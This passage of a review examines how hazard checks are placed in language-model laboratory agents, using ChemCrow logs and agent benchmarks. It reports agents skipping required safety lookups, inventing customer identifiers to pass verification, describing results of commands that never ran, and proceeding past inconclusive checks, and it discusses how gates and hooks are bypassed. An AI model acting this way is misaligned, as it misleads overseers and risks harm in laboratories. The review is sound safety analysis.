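# Hard-wired and model-chosen safety checks in language-model laboratory agents

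## Where a safety check can sit in a lab agent

A lab agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that plans or runs experiments by calling software tools or instruments in a loop. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) describes agents as language models with tools for interacting with their surroundings. Its examples include reading papers, planning syntheses and operating automated laboratories. Many lab agents also have a hazard checker, a tool that looks up or computes whether a substance, reaction or operation is dangerous or restricted. In some designs, the language model decides whether to use the checker. In others, ordinary program code automatically runs it on every proposed step and can stop the step.

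### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it needs a separate program to operate any equipment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. A program reads the request, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes either another call or a final answer. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) presented ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that used this loop.

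Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, asked their agent Coscientist to colour every other line of a plate in one colour, and a liquid-handling robot ran the protocol that the agent wrote. A hypothetical version of that task, done in single steps, illustrates the loop. The agent has a dispensing tool, a plate reader that measures colour, and a plate with 96 small wells in eight rows, A to H. Its first call requests 100 microlitres of blue dye in each well of row A. The program sends the command to the robot and reports back in a line of text that row A is full. The agent makes the same request for rows C, E and G, then calls the plate reader. The trace is the ordered record of these calls, with their inputs and results.

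The model might still name the wrong bottle, or write 1,000 microlitres instead of 100 and flood the plate. Suppose the laboratory also has a hazard checker that takes a liquid and a volume, looks up the liquid in a hazard list and compares the volume with what a well can hold.

### Four placements

The simplest design makes the checker an optional tool in the agent's list. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the default setting lets the model choose whether to call any tool. The agent in the dye task might check the blue dye once before row A, check every row, or never check.

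A prompted check adds a written instruction, such as "check every liquid before dispensing it". This makes the model more likely to call the check, but no code enforces it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models five instructions, ranging from mandatory tool use to none, on arithmetic, factual and code-tracing tasks. Telling a model to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling it to use them sparingly also cut calls on hard tasks, where it needed them. When the instructions asked for reasoning before each decision, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it would call a tool but then produced almost no valid calls, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. A lab agent could likewise say it will run a check and then not make a valid call. The percentages don't carry over to laboratories, though, because none of these tasks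 was a safety check and stronger models may well follow instructions better.

Some model interfaces have a setting that forces the model to call a named tool, such as a safety check. This is at best a partial remedy because the model still writes the tool's inputs, so it can check the wrong bottle and get a pass. According to Anthropic's documentation, the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject the setting with an error. A developer using those models can either ask for the check in the prompt or write code that runs it.

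A tool-embedded check is code that runs inside another tool. The volume comparison, for example, becomes part of the dispensing tool and runs on every dispensing call before the pump moves. *EAA* (2026), a system for operating materials-characterization instruments, has range limits of this kind inside its instrument functions. If a motor position is outside the range, the agent receives an error message and revises its call.

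Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, compared safety rules written in a prompt with the same rules embedded in code. Their agent processes X-ray data at Argonne National Laboratory's synchrotron and can also move motors there. They wrote 50 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe motor commands and ran each on four models against a simulated controller. When the rules were in a prompt of about 700 tokens (word fragments), 15 of the 200 trials let an unsafe command through, nine of them single moves that were too large. When the rules were five checks in the motor-control server, no unsafe commands got through. Tripathi and colleagues point out that this second result was guaranteed, because the server refuses whatever the rules forbid. It gives no evidence about hazards that the rules leave out. The 15 failures with the prompt are more informative, though they come from a single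 pass through the scenarios.

An embedded check runs only when the agent uses the tool that contains it. If the dye agent also has a Python tool that can send commands straight to the robot, the volume limit is not applied to those commands. The remaining placement, a pre-execution gate, avoids this problem by checking all proposed steps before they reach the equipment. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a gate that can allow a step, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a human. A gate can also keep track of the laboratory between steps. The gate in *LabEvolver* (2026) blocks a robot arm from taking the pH meter while the arm still holds a test tube, and *LabGuard* (2026) compares each action with a live record of what every container holds. In the dye task, a gate with such a record could refuse to add 200 microlitres to a well that already contains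 200, although either amount would fit alone.

Optional tools and prompted checks are both model-chosen, because they run only if the model calls them. Tool-embedded checks and gates are hard-wired.

### Certain to run, or certain in its verdict

Hard-wired checks are often called "deterministic", which can mean either that the check is certain to run or that it gives the same verdict each time on the same input. Hooks in Claude Code, a programming agent, show the difference. A hook is an action that the surrounding program triggers at a fixed point, such as before every file edit. Anthropic's guide contrasts this with "relying on the LLM to choose to run" such actions. But the hook can be either a fixed script or a question put to another language model, whose verdict may vary on the same input.

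| | Same verdict every time | Verdict can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only if the model calls it | Hazard-list lookup offered as a tool | Second model offered as an adviser |
| Runs on every step | Volume limit in a gate | Reviewer model |

A reviewer model, a second language model that judges each proposed step before it runs, belongs in the bottom right cell. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked several models for the same safety judgements three times each at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 6.8% of the pairs of verdicts disagreed. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found a similar range of disagreement, from 0.13% to 9.7%, among models that compare chatbot answers. The main judge in that study had a flip rate of about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed,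 so the instability is mostly in close calls. That study did not test safety reviews, but close calls are also where a laboratory would most want a second opinion.

A database lookup has the opposite weakness. It returns the same entry every time, but if it is an optional tool, the model may never call it. The entry can also be wrong or missing. If a list omits a hazardous substance, every query for that substance gives a false all-clear. Fixed rules also cover only what someone has written down. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a gate for a trapped-ion laboratory and limits the gate's guarantees to hardware protection, such as caps on radio-frequency power, so they don't cover whether the experiment makes sense.

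### The chain of conditions

A model-chosen check stops a hazardous step only if the model calls the checker with the right input, the checker detects the hazard, and the model obeys the warning. Write q for the probability of the call, r for the probability of detection once the call has happened, and o for the probability that the model obeys once it has a warning. Then

P(stopped by a model-chosen check) = q × r × o

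A gate needs neither the model's call nor its obedience, because code supplies both. Its weak point is coverage. Write g for the share of routes to the equipment that the gate covers, counting each route by how many hazardous steps travel along it. Then

P(stopped by a gate) = g × r

The second formula also fits a tool-embedded check, with g as the share of hazardous steps that pass through that one tool.

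The numbers below are illustrative and come from no experiment. An agent proposes 1,000 steps, of which 20 are hazardous.

| Design | Values | Hazardous steps stopped, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-chosen check | q = 0.8, r = 0.9, o = 0.9 | about 13 |
| Gate, same checker | g = 1, r = 0.9 | 18 |
| Gate, weaker checker | g = 1, r = 0.6 | 12 |

The model-chosen check misses about a third of the hazardous steps, although each stage succeeds at least 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.65. Hard-wiring the same checker recovers five of the missed steps. Hard-wiring a worse checker recovers none, a realistic case if the code can apply only crude rules while the model could have consulted a good database. With equal checkers, hard-wiring is better only if g exceeds q × o, which is 0.72 here. A gate that misses 30% of hazardous traffic therefore does slightly worse than the model-chosen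 check.

If the checker wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, a full gate blocks 49 of the 980. With the 18 correct stops, that makes 67 blocks, nearly three quarters of them mistaken. If the model calls the checker and obeys its warnings at the same rates as before, the model-chosen design would halt only about 35 safe steps, because skipping checks and ignoring warnings prevents some mistaken stops as well as some correct ones.

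### What the formulas assume

Both products treat their probabilities as fixed. This assumption is least safe for q, because a model may call the checker more often when it suspects danger. Suppose it checks 95% of hazardous steps and half of the safe ones. An audit of the trace would show checks on about 51% of all steps, which would make the agent look careless. But q must be measured on hazardous steps alone, so it is 0.95, and the design stops 15 hazardous steps instead of 13.

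It is unclear how much a model's suspicion determines whether it runs a check. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of their six models to predict whether a task needed a tool. It scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the models' actual tool calls matched its predictions poorly. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports a related gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it when acting. A model that can recognise a hazard may therefore still not check it.

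Even with the same checker, r also differs between the two designs because a model checks only what it suspects. Suppose 16 of the 20 hazards are familiar and four are obscure, and the checker detects 95% of the familiar ones and half of the obscure ones. A model that checks only the 16 familiar ones has q = 0.8 and r = 0.95. A gate sends all 20 through the checker, which lowers r to 0.86. The gate still stops more hazards, about 17 against 14, but using one design's r for the other would misstate the difference.

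Only the trace is evidence for q, because an agent can say in its answer that it checked the dye when no check ran. Tripathi and colleagues saw leading models return a full comparison of two calibrations, with file sizes and a table of results, for commands that had never run. In their system, the gateway that connects to the models could silently drop a tool call, and the model went on to describe the outcome anyway.

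The equivalent mistake for gates is to assume g = 1. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their gate, assuming that the equipment accepts commands only from the gate. Someone has to enforce that condition through the wiring and network permissions. Computer-security engineers likewise expect any access control to be impossible to bypass, and they also want it to be tamper-proof and small enough to test thoroughly. Anthropic's hooks guide gives an everyday example of a bypass, in which a check attached to the file-editing tools misses files that the agent changes through a shell command.

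The value of r also depends on what the system does when a check can't give a result. According to the same guide, if a hook script crashes with an unexpected error code, the action usually goes ahead unless the developer has set that hook to block on failure. Letting a step through when the check errors or finds no data is called failing open, and blocking it is called failing closed. A gate that fails open can't detect unsafe steps while its database is offline, whereas one that fails closed blocks safe steps during every outage.

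Finally, the formulas count each step once, but agents retry refused steps. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same command, so the agent has to change something before the step can pass. A reviewer model may answer differently the second time. If each review were an independent draw with r = 0.9, a hazardous step submitted three times would be refused every time only 73% of the time. Real reviewers are more consistent than that on clear cases, so 73% is a pessimistic bound for those cases and a fairer figure for close calls. Repetition can also help. Qin and colleagues note that a monitor that keeps checking while a violation continues has several chances to catch it.

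## Lab agents that rely on the model to call the checker

ChemCrow is an early example of a lab agent with its own hazard checkers. Bran and colleagues described it in a 2023 preprint, with 17 tools, and in a May 2024 journal article, with 18. It ran on GPT-4 and could send work to RoboRXN, a robotic synthesis platform at IBM, where it made an insect repellent and three catalysts. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so ChemCrow's behavior is now mostly of historical interest. But its design is still in use, and the published material is detailed enough to show what triggered the checks.

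### The three safety tools

ControlledChemicalCheck looks a substance up on lists of chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them. The lists come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban on chemical weapons, and from the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. The tool accepts a CAS number, which identifies a substance in a standard registry, or a SMILES string, which represents a molecule's structure as text. If the substance isn't on any list, the tool compares its structure with those of the listed substances and returns a warning when the highest similarity is above 0.35.

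The measure is the Tanimoto similarity. Software breaks each molecule into small fragments, each consisting of an atom and its immediate neighbours. If one molecule has a distinct fragments, the other has b, and they share c, then

T = c / (a + b − c)

Suppose a new molecule has 20 fragments and a listed one has 16. If they share ten, T is 10/26, or 0.38, and the tool warns. If they share nine, T is 9/27, or 0.33, and it doesn't.

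A threshold of 0.35 catches fairly loose resemblances. ChemCrow also helped to design a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light at a chosen wavelength, and Bran and colleagues report that its similarity to its three closest relatives in the training data was 0.373 to 0.385. All three scores would trigger a warning on the hazard tool's scale, though the comparison may have used a different set of fragments. The tool also takes the highest score over whole lists, so every entry adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless molecule had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold against each of 300 entries. It would draw a warning 26% of the time. Listed compounds often resemble one another, which would lower that figure. Bran and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate.

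The similarity warning was new in the journal version. The 2023 tool, then called ChemicalWeaponCheck, accepted only CAS numbers. An unregistered molecule has no CAS number, so the older tool couldn't screen it. This mattered because another ChemCrow tool generates variants of known molecules.

ExplosiveCheck looks up a substance in PubChem, a public chemical database, and reports whether it is classed as explosive under the Globally Harmonized System, the international scheme for hazard labels. A toxic or corrosive substance passes both checks if it isn't classed as explosive and doesn't resemble a listed weapon or precursor.

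SafetySummary is broader in scope. It passes PubChem data to a language model, which summarises the risks to the operator, the official hazard classification, the environmental risks and the societal impact. If PubChem has no information, GPT-4 is allowed to fill the gap from its training, but its output must state this. A missing record therefore produces a readable paragraph instead of an error, and the reader relies on the model's disclosure to tell recalled facts from retrieved ones.

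### What "automatically invoked" means

Bran and colleagues describe both ControlledChemicalCheck and ExplosiveCheck as automatically invoked when a user asks for a synthesis, which suggests that code triggers them. The preprint supports this reading, with references to "hard-coded guidelines" and a series of filters that run whenever the agent receives a prompt. In the journal version, "hard-coded guidelines" became "a combination of hard-coded and prompted guidelines", so at least some of the checks were instructions to the model. The main text doesn't specify which checks were hard-coded and which were prompted.

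PromptHub's *Chem Crow Agent System Message*, a third-party page, reproduces the instructions as a prompt with four checks for the model to make before anything else.

| What the user asks for | What the model must check | What it must do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or execute a synthesis, find a similar molecule, or modify a molecule | Is the molecule a controlled chemical, or highly similar to one? | Stop at once with an error |
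| Anything involving molecules | Is any of them a controlled chemical? | Put a warning in the final answer |
| Plan a synthesis | Is any reactant or product explosive? | Put a warning in the final answer |
| Execute a synthesis | Is any reactant or product explosive? | Ask the user for permission to continue |

The list of checks in the prompt ends with "Do not skip these steps." Because the checks are only prompted, the model can fail to follow even the instruction to "immediately stop execution". The agent loop keeps running as long as the model keeps writing tool calls.

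The instructions are also hard to follow exactly. The explosives check is supposed to come first and cover the reactants, but nobody knows the reactants until the planning tool returns a route. A model can check the product first and the reactants later, or leave the whole check until after planning. The controlled-chemical checks apply to the molecule the user asked for and any others in the question, so a reactant that appears only in the planned route is checked only for explosives.

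In the preprint, Bran and colleagues wrote that they had designed their safety protocols to resist prompt engineering, meaning attempts to get round the rules by wording a request cleverly. They report no test of this, and the claim doesn't appear in the journal version. The claim would be hard to defend for the checks in the table. In PromptHub's copy, the user's question goes into the same prompt, directly after the order not to skip steps, so the model has to weigh one against the other.

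### What the run logs show

The best evidence on who called the checks is ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*, a set of logs that White's laboratory at the University of Rochester published from the original experiments. Each log traces a run and includes the model's written thoughts. In the runs described here, every hazard check appears as a tool call that the model wrote.

One user asked for a novel, legal compound with properties similar to those of the nerve agent sarin. The model converted the name to a structure and then called ChemicalWeaponCheck, which returned a message that it needed a CAS number. The model looked the number up, called the tool again, got a match and refused the request. Most tasks pass through the name-to-structure converter, so it is a natural place to embed a check. In this run it returned sarin's structure without any warning, so that version evidently didn't flag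 even a listed weapon, though a later version might. It is less clear from this run that the checker prevented anything, because GPT-4 without tools also refused the request.

The table below compares six of the synthesis runs in the repository, which also holds others, such as those for aspirin and atorvastatin.

| Run | Weapons-list check | Explosives check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitroglycerin, plan only | No | Yes | Model refused |
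| Ricci's catalyst, plan only | Yes | Yes, but it returned an error | Model gave a plan and advised caution |
| Takemoto's catalyst, plan only | Yes | Yes | Model gave a plan |
| Variant of paracetamol, plan only | No | No | Model gave a plan |
| Insect repellent DEET, plan and robot | No | Yes, after planning | User confirmed, robot ran |
| Takemoto's catalyst, robot | No | No | User confirmed, robot started |

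The model called both checkers in two runs and neither in two others. When asked only to write a plan for making the Takemoto catalyst, it screened the catalyst against the weapons lists and then for explosiveness. Oddly, it skipped both checks when asked to make the catalyst on a real robot, and went straight from looking up the structure to execution.

Six runs are too few to estimate how often the model skips the check, and they don't all come from the same version of the agent. The tools in the robotic Takemoto run have different names from those in the other logs, and the developers may have changed the safety instructions between runs. PromptHub's copy of the prompt is probably newer than all six runs, since it mentions similarity to controlled chemicals and the tool in the logs had no similarity feature. The missing calls therefore can't fairly be counted as violations of that prompt.

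The logs are more useful for testing the phrase "automatically invoked". If code had called the weapons check on every synthesis request, all six runs should contain its result, but only two do. The preprint also lists molecule modification among the requests that trigger the check. In two logs the model modified a molecule, phenol in one and paracetamol in the other, and neither log contains a weapons check. The execution tool printed its other internal steps, such as fetching routes, choosing one and correcting the list of robot actions, but no hazard check. Code could have run the checks without printing anything, but "automatically" most likely meant that the model would call the checker without the user having to ask.

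Outsiders can't settle the matter from the code because Bran and colleagues withheld the complete version, citing safety concerns. Their 2023 public release contained ten tools but left out synthesis planning and execution, the two tools in which an embedded check would matter most. The PyPI page for the public *ChemCrow* package also warns that it lacks some of the paper's tools and won't reproduce the paper's results, but the reason given is restrictions on the use of outside services.

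Two of the runs also show that a check can run and still achieve little. For DEET, the model gave ExplosiveCheck a single line of text that joined the product's structure to the names of both reactants. The tool returned that the "molecule" was not known to be explosive, and the model's final answer applied this result to the product and both reactants. In other logs, the same tool had rejected a single well-formed structure and returned a request for a CAS number, so it is doubtful that it looked up all three substances, or any of them. In the earlier formula, r may therefore have been close to zero even though the model called the tool.

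For Ricci's catalyst, the input was correct but the data were missing. ExplosiveCheck returned an error message with a note that the molecule might have no hazard rating and a recommendation to confirm with other tools. The model wrote that it would "proceed with caution" and then called the planning tool, without trying SafetySummary or a web search. With a hard-wired gate, the developer decides in advance whether a failed check stops the run (fails closed) or lets it continue (fails open). Here that decision was left to the model during the run, and it continued. It did tell the user that the explosives check had been inconclusive.

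### The check that code did enforce

ChemCrow had one safeguard that didn't depend on the model. Bran and colleagues built a request for the user's permission into the execution tool. This is a tool-embedded check with a human as the judge. In both robot runs, the tool prepared the list of actions, prompted the user to confirm the launch and waited for a yes or no. The prompt appeared even in the Takemoto run, where the model had not called any hazard checker.

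The agent could also ask permission through Human, a separate tool that let the model ask the user questions. The prompt's rule about explosives in an executed synthesis presumably relied on something like it. That request reaches the user only if the model has first run the explosives check, understood the result and decided to ask, whereas the launch confirmation needs none of those steps.

The weakness of the launch question is that users may not know the hazards when they answer it. In the Takemoto log, the earlier messages concern an ingredient the robot didn't recognise, the units and the volume of solvent, but no hazards. An experienced chemist might not need to be told, but Bran and colleagues also present ChemCrow as a way to make chemistry accessible to non-experts, who would be approving a reaction without the information they need to judge it. Running the checkers inside the execution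 tool and printing their results next to the launch question would have given users most of that information.

RoboRXN enforced a different kind of rule by rejecting procedures it couldn't carry out, such as those with too little solvent. A language model then revised the procedure until it passed. Bran and colleagues say this alleviates concerns about laboratory safety. It probably prevents some mishaps, but the platform was testing whether the robot could perform the steps, and those steps could still produce a dangerous reaction.

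They also argue that extensive safeguards weren't yet essential, because ChemCrow's risks were similar to those of the individual tools it combined, and because human operators closely review work on any automated chemistry platform. This position is reasonable for a supervised research prototype in 2023, but it relies mostly on the reviewers and becomes weaker as agents run more experiments with less supervision.

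### What the 14 evaluation tasks measured

None of ChemCrow's 14 evaluation tasks measured how reliably the model called the checkers. Four expert chemists scored the written answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion, but they did not work from the traces. Bran and colleagues also added a summarising step that removed ChemCrow's thought-and-action format so that the chemists would not recognise which answers were ChemCrow's. The chemists could therefore see at most a statement that a check had taken place.

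GPT-4 also graded the answers, and it gave safety checks little weight. In ur-whitelab's log of the Takemoto planning task, the grader praised ChemCrow for stating that the catalyst was neither a known weapon nor a known explosive. It gave that answer 7 out of 10 and gave GPT-4 without tools 9, though the researchers later judged that the route GPT-4 proposed did not lead to the target. The paracetamol variant had no hazard check, and the grader did not list this as a weakness.

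A hazard check visibly stopped only one task in the set, Task 11, which asked for a molecule similar to nitroglycerin. ChemCrow found that the molecule was explosive and halted, so Bran and colleagues left the task unscored. A correct stop therefore adds nothing to an agent's score, while an agent that skipped the check and wrote a fluent plan could have scored well.

At least eight of the 14 tasks involve a synthesis, so Bran and colleagues could have repeated them and counted how often the model ran the checks it was supposed to run. The only task they repeated was a comparison of two catalysts. They repeated it five times and looked at whether the chemistry agreed between runs. Even a full count would have estimated q, the chance that the model calls the checker on a hazardous step, poorly, because nearly all the syntheses were of ordinary drugs, catalysts and an insect repellent.

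### Later toolsets and agents

ChemMCP is a chemistry toolset from the Ohio State University group that built the chemistry agent ChemToolAgent. Its safety tool resembles SafetySummary. According to OSU NLP Group's *SafetyCheck*, a documentation page from June 2025, the tool looks up a molecule online and summarizes its hazard classification, health and laboratory risks, and any societal concerns. Given ethanol's structure, it returns a paragraph that first describes ethanol as highly flammable and a potential irritant to skin and eyes.

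A model can request SafetyCheck through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, or a programmer can call it directly from Python. Through the protocol, the check is optional unless the developer adds an instruction to use it. With Python, a developer could run it on every proposed step, which would make it hard-wired. Whether the check is model-chosen or hard-wired therefore depends on how the whole agent is built, and can differ between laboratories that use the same tool.

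The form of the output makes the second use awkward, though, because code can't act directly on a paragraph about flammability as it can on a match in a weapons list. A developer who wanted a gate would need a rule that turns the summary into a decision, or a reviewer model to read it.

The table below classifies these checks along with those of four agents from 2026 that appeared in the previous section.

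| System | What it checks | Who or what triggers the check | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCrow, weapons and explosives checks | Substances | The model, probably on written instructions | Prompted |
| ChemCrow, SafetySummary | Substances | The model | Optional tool |
| ChemCrow, launch confirmation | Permission to start the robot | Code in the execution tool | Tool-embedded |
| ChemMCP, SafetyCheck | Substances | The model, or a developer's own code | Optional tool by default |
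| EAA | Ranges of instrument settings | Code in the instrument functions | Tool-embedded |
| APEXA | Motor commands | Code in the motor-control server | Tool-embedded |
| LabEvolver | Conflicts between robot actions | Code that examines each step | Gate |
| LabGuard | Actions against the contents of containers | Code that examines each step | Gate |

In this small group, the model triggers the checks on substances, and code triggers the checks on equipment and the state of the laboratory. One reason may be that equipment limits are easier to automate. A motor command already contains the number that code must compare with a limit, but a substance may be given as a trade name, a structure or a registry number. In the ChemCrow logs, the model repeatedly converts one of these into another before the checker will accept it.

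That difficulty doesn't explain ChemCrow's design. Its planning and execution tools already took a molecular structure as input, and from 2024 ControlledChemicalCheck accepted structures too. The developers could have made the planning tool run the weapons check on that structure before returning a route.

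## How often models skip a required check or answer from memory

The ChemCrow logs show that a model can skip a hazard check, but not how often. To estimate q well, one would give a model many hazardous laboratory tasks with written orders to check, then count how often it called the checker on the right substance. Six studies of other tasks come close, but none includes that count. They cover skipped lookups in customer service and aviation, answers about software given without evidence, invented customer details, price lookups for chemicals, and science questions where looking things up made the answers worse.

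### Mandatory lookups that never happen

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow written manuals. Its 285 tasks covered six domains: airline, retail and telecom customer service, company purchasing and travel, aircraft cabin safety, and the doctor's job in a video game. The agent received the manual, a set of tools and a request, so the lookups the manual required were prompted checks.

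A language model wrote the grading rules for each task, such as that the agent must check the inventory before creating a purchase order. It also wrote a separate formal model of the same passage of the manual. A logic solver then searched for sequences of up to 16 calls for which the rules and the formal model gave different results. An automated loop repaired the conflicts it could. Anand and colleagues left out the tasks that still had conflicts and inspected the rest by hand. A program then compared each trace with the rules, so grading needed no judgement.

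Six models ran each task five times: Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.6 36B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 8B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The runs produced 10,895 rule failures. In 58% of them, the agent never made a required call with matching inputs. In another 18%, the agent failed an ordering rule because it never made the anchor call, which fixes the order, such as an inventory check that has to come before a purchase. Together, these missing calls make up 76% of the failures. Only 2% came from making the right calls in the wrong order.

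These percentages are shares of failures, not rates per task. An agent that broke one rule in a thousand could produce the same 76%. Anand and colleagues also give the average number of rules per task, which implies very roughly 38,000 rules across all 8,550 runs. On that estimate, agents broke a little over a quarter of the rules, and about a fifth of the total were broken because a call was missing. The miss rate for required calls alone must be higher, since some rules forbid a call and a model can't break those by skipping one.

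A call with the wrong inputs also counts as missing. This is appropriate for q, because a hazard check on the wrong substance is no better than no check. It also means that some counted failures could be only differences in wording. Anand and colleagues removed rules that demanded an exact delivery address, for instance, but a few similar rules may remain.

Almost all of the most frequently skipped calls gather information. Agents failed to look up item details 615 times, inventory 449 times and flight status 306 times. In the cabin-safety tasks, they failed to process a hazard report 227 times. Processing a hazard report is the closest thing in the data to a laboratory safety check, but the count doesn't show how often the manual required it.

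One kind of skipping, in which an agent changes something before looking anything up, has been measured per attempt. In cabin safety, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 35% of attempts and Gemma 4 in 66%. In retail, the worst model did it in 8% of attempts, and Gemma 4 never did. Some cabin emergencies may properly begin with an action, so the cabin figures probably overstate the problem. Even so, a model's record in one domain is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

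A model that looks something up before acting may still skip other required lookups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B each looked up the order and then immediately changed it in all five attempts. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and left it alone. A lab agent that checks a reaction's product but not its reactants would leave a trace similar to those of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B.

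The same model could also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Qwen3 8B passed 51% of the purchasing and travel tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15% all five times. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the model will perform a prompted check on the next.

### Correct answers without evidence

A model may also skip a lookup because it already has an answer. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested for this in *AgentLTL* with questions about software. With the help of Claude Opus 4.7, they wrote ten questions about each of 16 public Python repositories, asking which file defines a given function or class. They gave the questions to three models that could list directories and read files. The default prompt already told the models to read the source code and not to rely on memory. A strict prompt allowed only facts from files the model had opened, and told it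 to say it didn't know if it found no evidence. Each model answered all 160 questions twice under each prompt, which gave 1,917 valid traces.

A program then extracted every file path, function name and other identifier from the final answer. The answer counted as grounded only if all of these appeared in the output of the file-reading tool. The table gives correct answers as shares of all answers.

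| Model | Correct but not grounded, default prompt | Correct but not grounded, strict prompt | Correct and grounded, default prompt | Correct and grounded, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.7% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.8% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

Under the default prompt, about 97% of the correct answers were not grounded. The strict prompt lowered this only to about 93%.

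These figures include failures other than answering from memory. An answer inferred from a directory listing fails, because a listed path counts as evidence only if the model also opened the file. A single unsupported name is also enough to fail a long answer. In one trace, Qwen3.5-397B read several files and wrote an answer with 76 identifiers, 53 of which had support. Under the strict prompt, the same model made about seven more file-reading calls per question, and 96% of its answers still failed.

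In other traces, the model does seem to answer from memory. Asked about a function in the plotting library matplotlib, Qwen3.5-9B listed three directories, opened no files, and named the package's main file. The function was in a helper folder the model had never looked at.

Elkoussy and Perez also asked another language model whether each trace supported its answer. It accepted 6.4% of the answers, compared with 20.9% for the rule, and the two agreed on individual answers barely more often than chance. The experiment shows that models often give answers their traces don't fully support, even when told not to, but it can't show how many of those answers came from memory.

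Refusals pass the rule automatically because they contain no identifiers. They made up 92% of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B under the strict prompt and 71% of those from Gemma-4-31B. Elkoussy and Perez treat this as a limitation of their measure, which it is for question answering. In a laboratory, a refusal would be a fairly good outcome, since the agent fails closed by stopping when it lacks evidence.

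### Calls with invented inputs

Sometimes a model makes the required call but invents the input. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B on simulated customer service, where the agent must verify a customer's identity before changing an account. In one retail task, the customer was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent called the identity lookup with the name John Doe and the ZIP code 12345. The simulated system accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

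Sah and colleagues report invented or unsupported identifiers at a rate of 93.7% for GPT-OSS-20B in retail tasks, and 45.9% in retail and 68.9% in airline tasks for GLM-4-9B. The John Doe case is clear enough, but these percentages need some caution. The paper describes the 93.7% figure as a share of all episodes in one place and as a share of safety failures in another. Its definition also covers any identifier that didn't come from data the agent had retrieved, so it may include genuine details that a customer supplied.

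The laboratory equivalent is a hazard check on a registry number that the model made up. If the number belongs to a harmless substance, the checker reports no hazard and the trace shows a completed check, so an audit that only counts calls would overestimate q. The DEET run in the ChemCrow logs, where the model joined three substances into one input, was a milder case of the same problem. Sah and colleagues propose a hard-wired remedy, in which code rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. A lab agent's code could accept a registry number only if the name-conversion tool had returned it.

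### Chemistry agents that don't look things up

*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) introduces ChemCost, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the cost of the ingredients for each of 1,427 reactions. The agent can look up chemical names, fetch supplier quotes, compute molecular weights and do arithmetic, in up to 40 steps. Several chemistry-specialised models and the general-purpose Qwen3-235B made almost no tool calls. None of them priced more than 6.2% of the reactions to within 25% of the correct figure, while the best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did so for 50.6%.

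Two of the specialised models, ChemDFM and ChemLLM, identified ingredients about as well as the leading models did, so a lack of chemical knowledge doesn't explain their scores. It is unclear whether they judged the tools unnecessary or couldn't write valid calls. Either way, a laboratory would miss the checks, and a developer who picks a chemistry-specialised model to improve safety may get fewer of them.

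For five stronger models, the trace analysis gives something close to q for a price lookup. After correctly identifying an ingredient, the models requested a quote for it between 54% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 79% (Kimi K2.5) of the time. Some of the remaining ingredients may have been solvents, which the task leaves out of the cost, so the models probably wrongly skipped a smaller share of lookups than these figures imply.

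For four of the five models, however, runs that produced a wrong price contained 7% to 52% more calls than successful ones, so too few calls was not the usual cause. The extra calls were mostly repeated requests for quotes. Only GPT-5 made fewer calls in its failed runs, by about 14%, which suggests that it stopped early or estimated prices from memory.

When three of the leading models had to answer from memory instead of using the tools, the best score was only 7.4%. Models probably recall hazards better than prices, since a model is more likely to remember that acetone is flammable than what a supplier charges for five grams of a catalyst. But for an obscure intermediate, its memory of the hazards may be as unreliable as its memory of the price.

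In *ChemOrch*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and o1-mini to generate chemistry training data. They noticed that on complex instructions, the model often wrote advice such as "You can use PubChem to search" instead of running the search. They called this laziness and didn't report how often it happened. A lab agent might similarly tell the user to consult the safety data sheet, which sounds diligent but leaves the check undone.

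### Why a model skips a call

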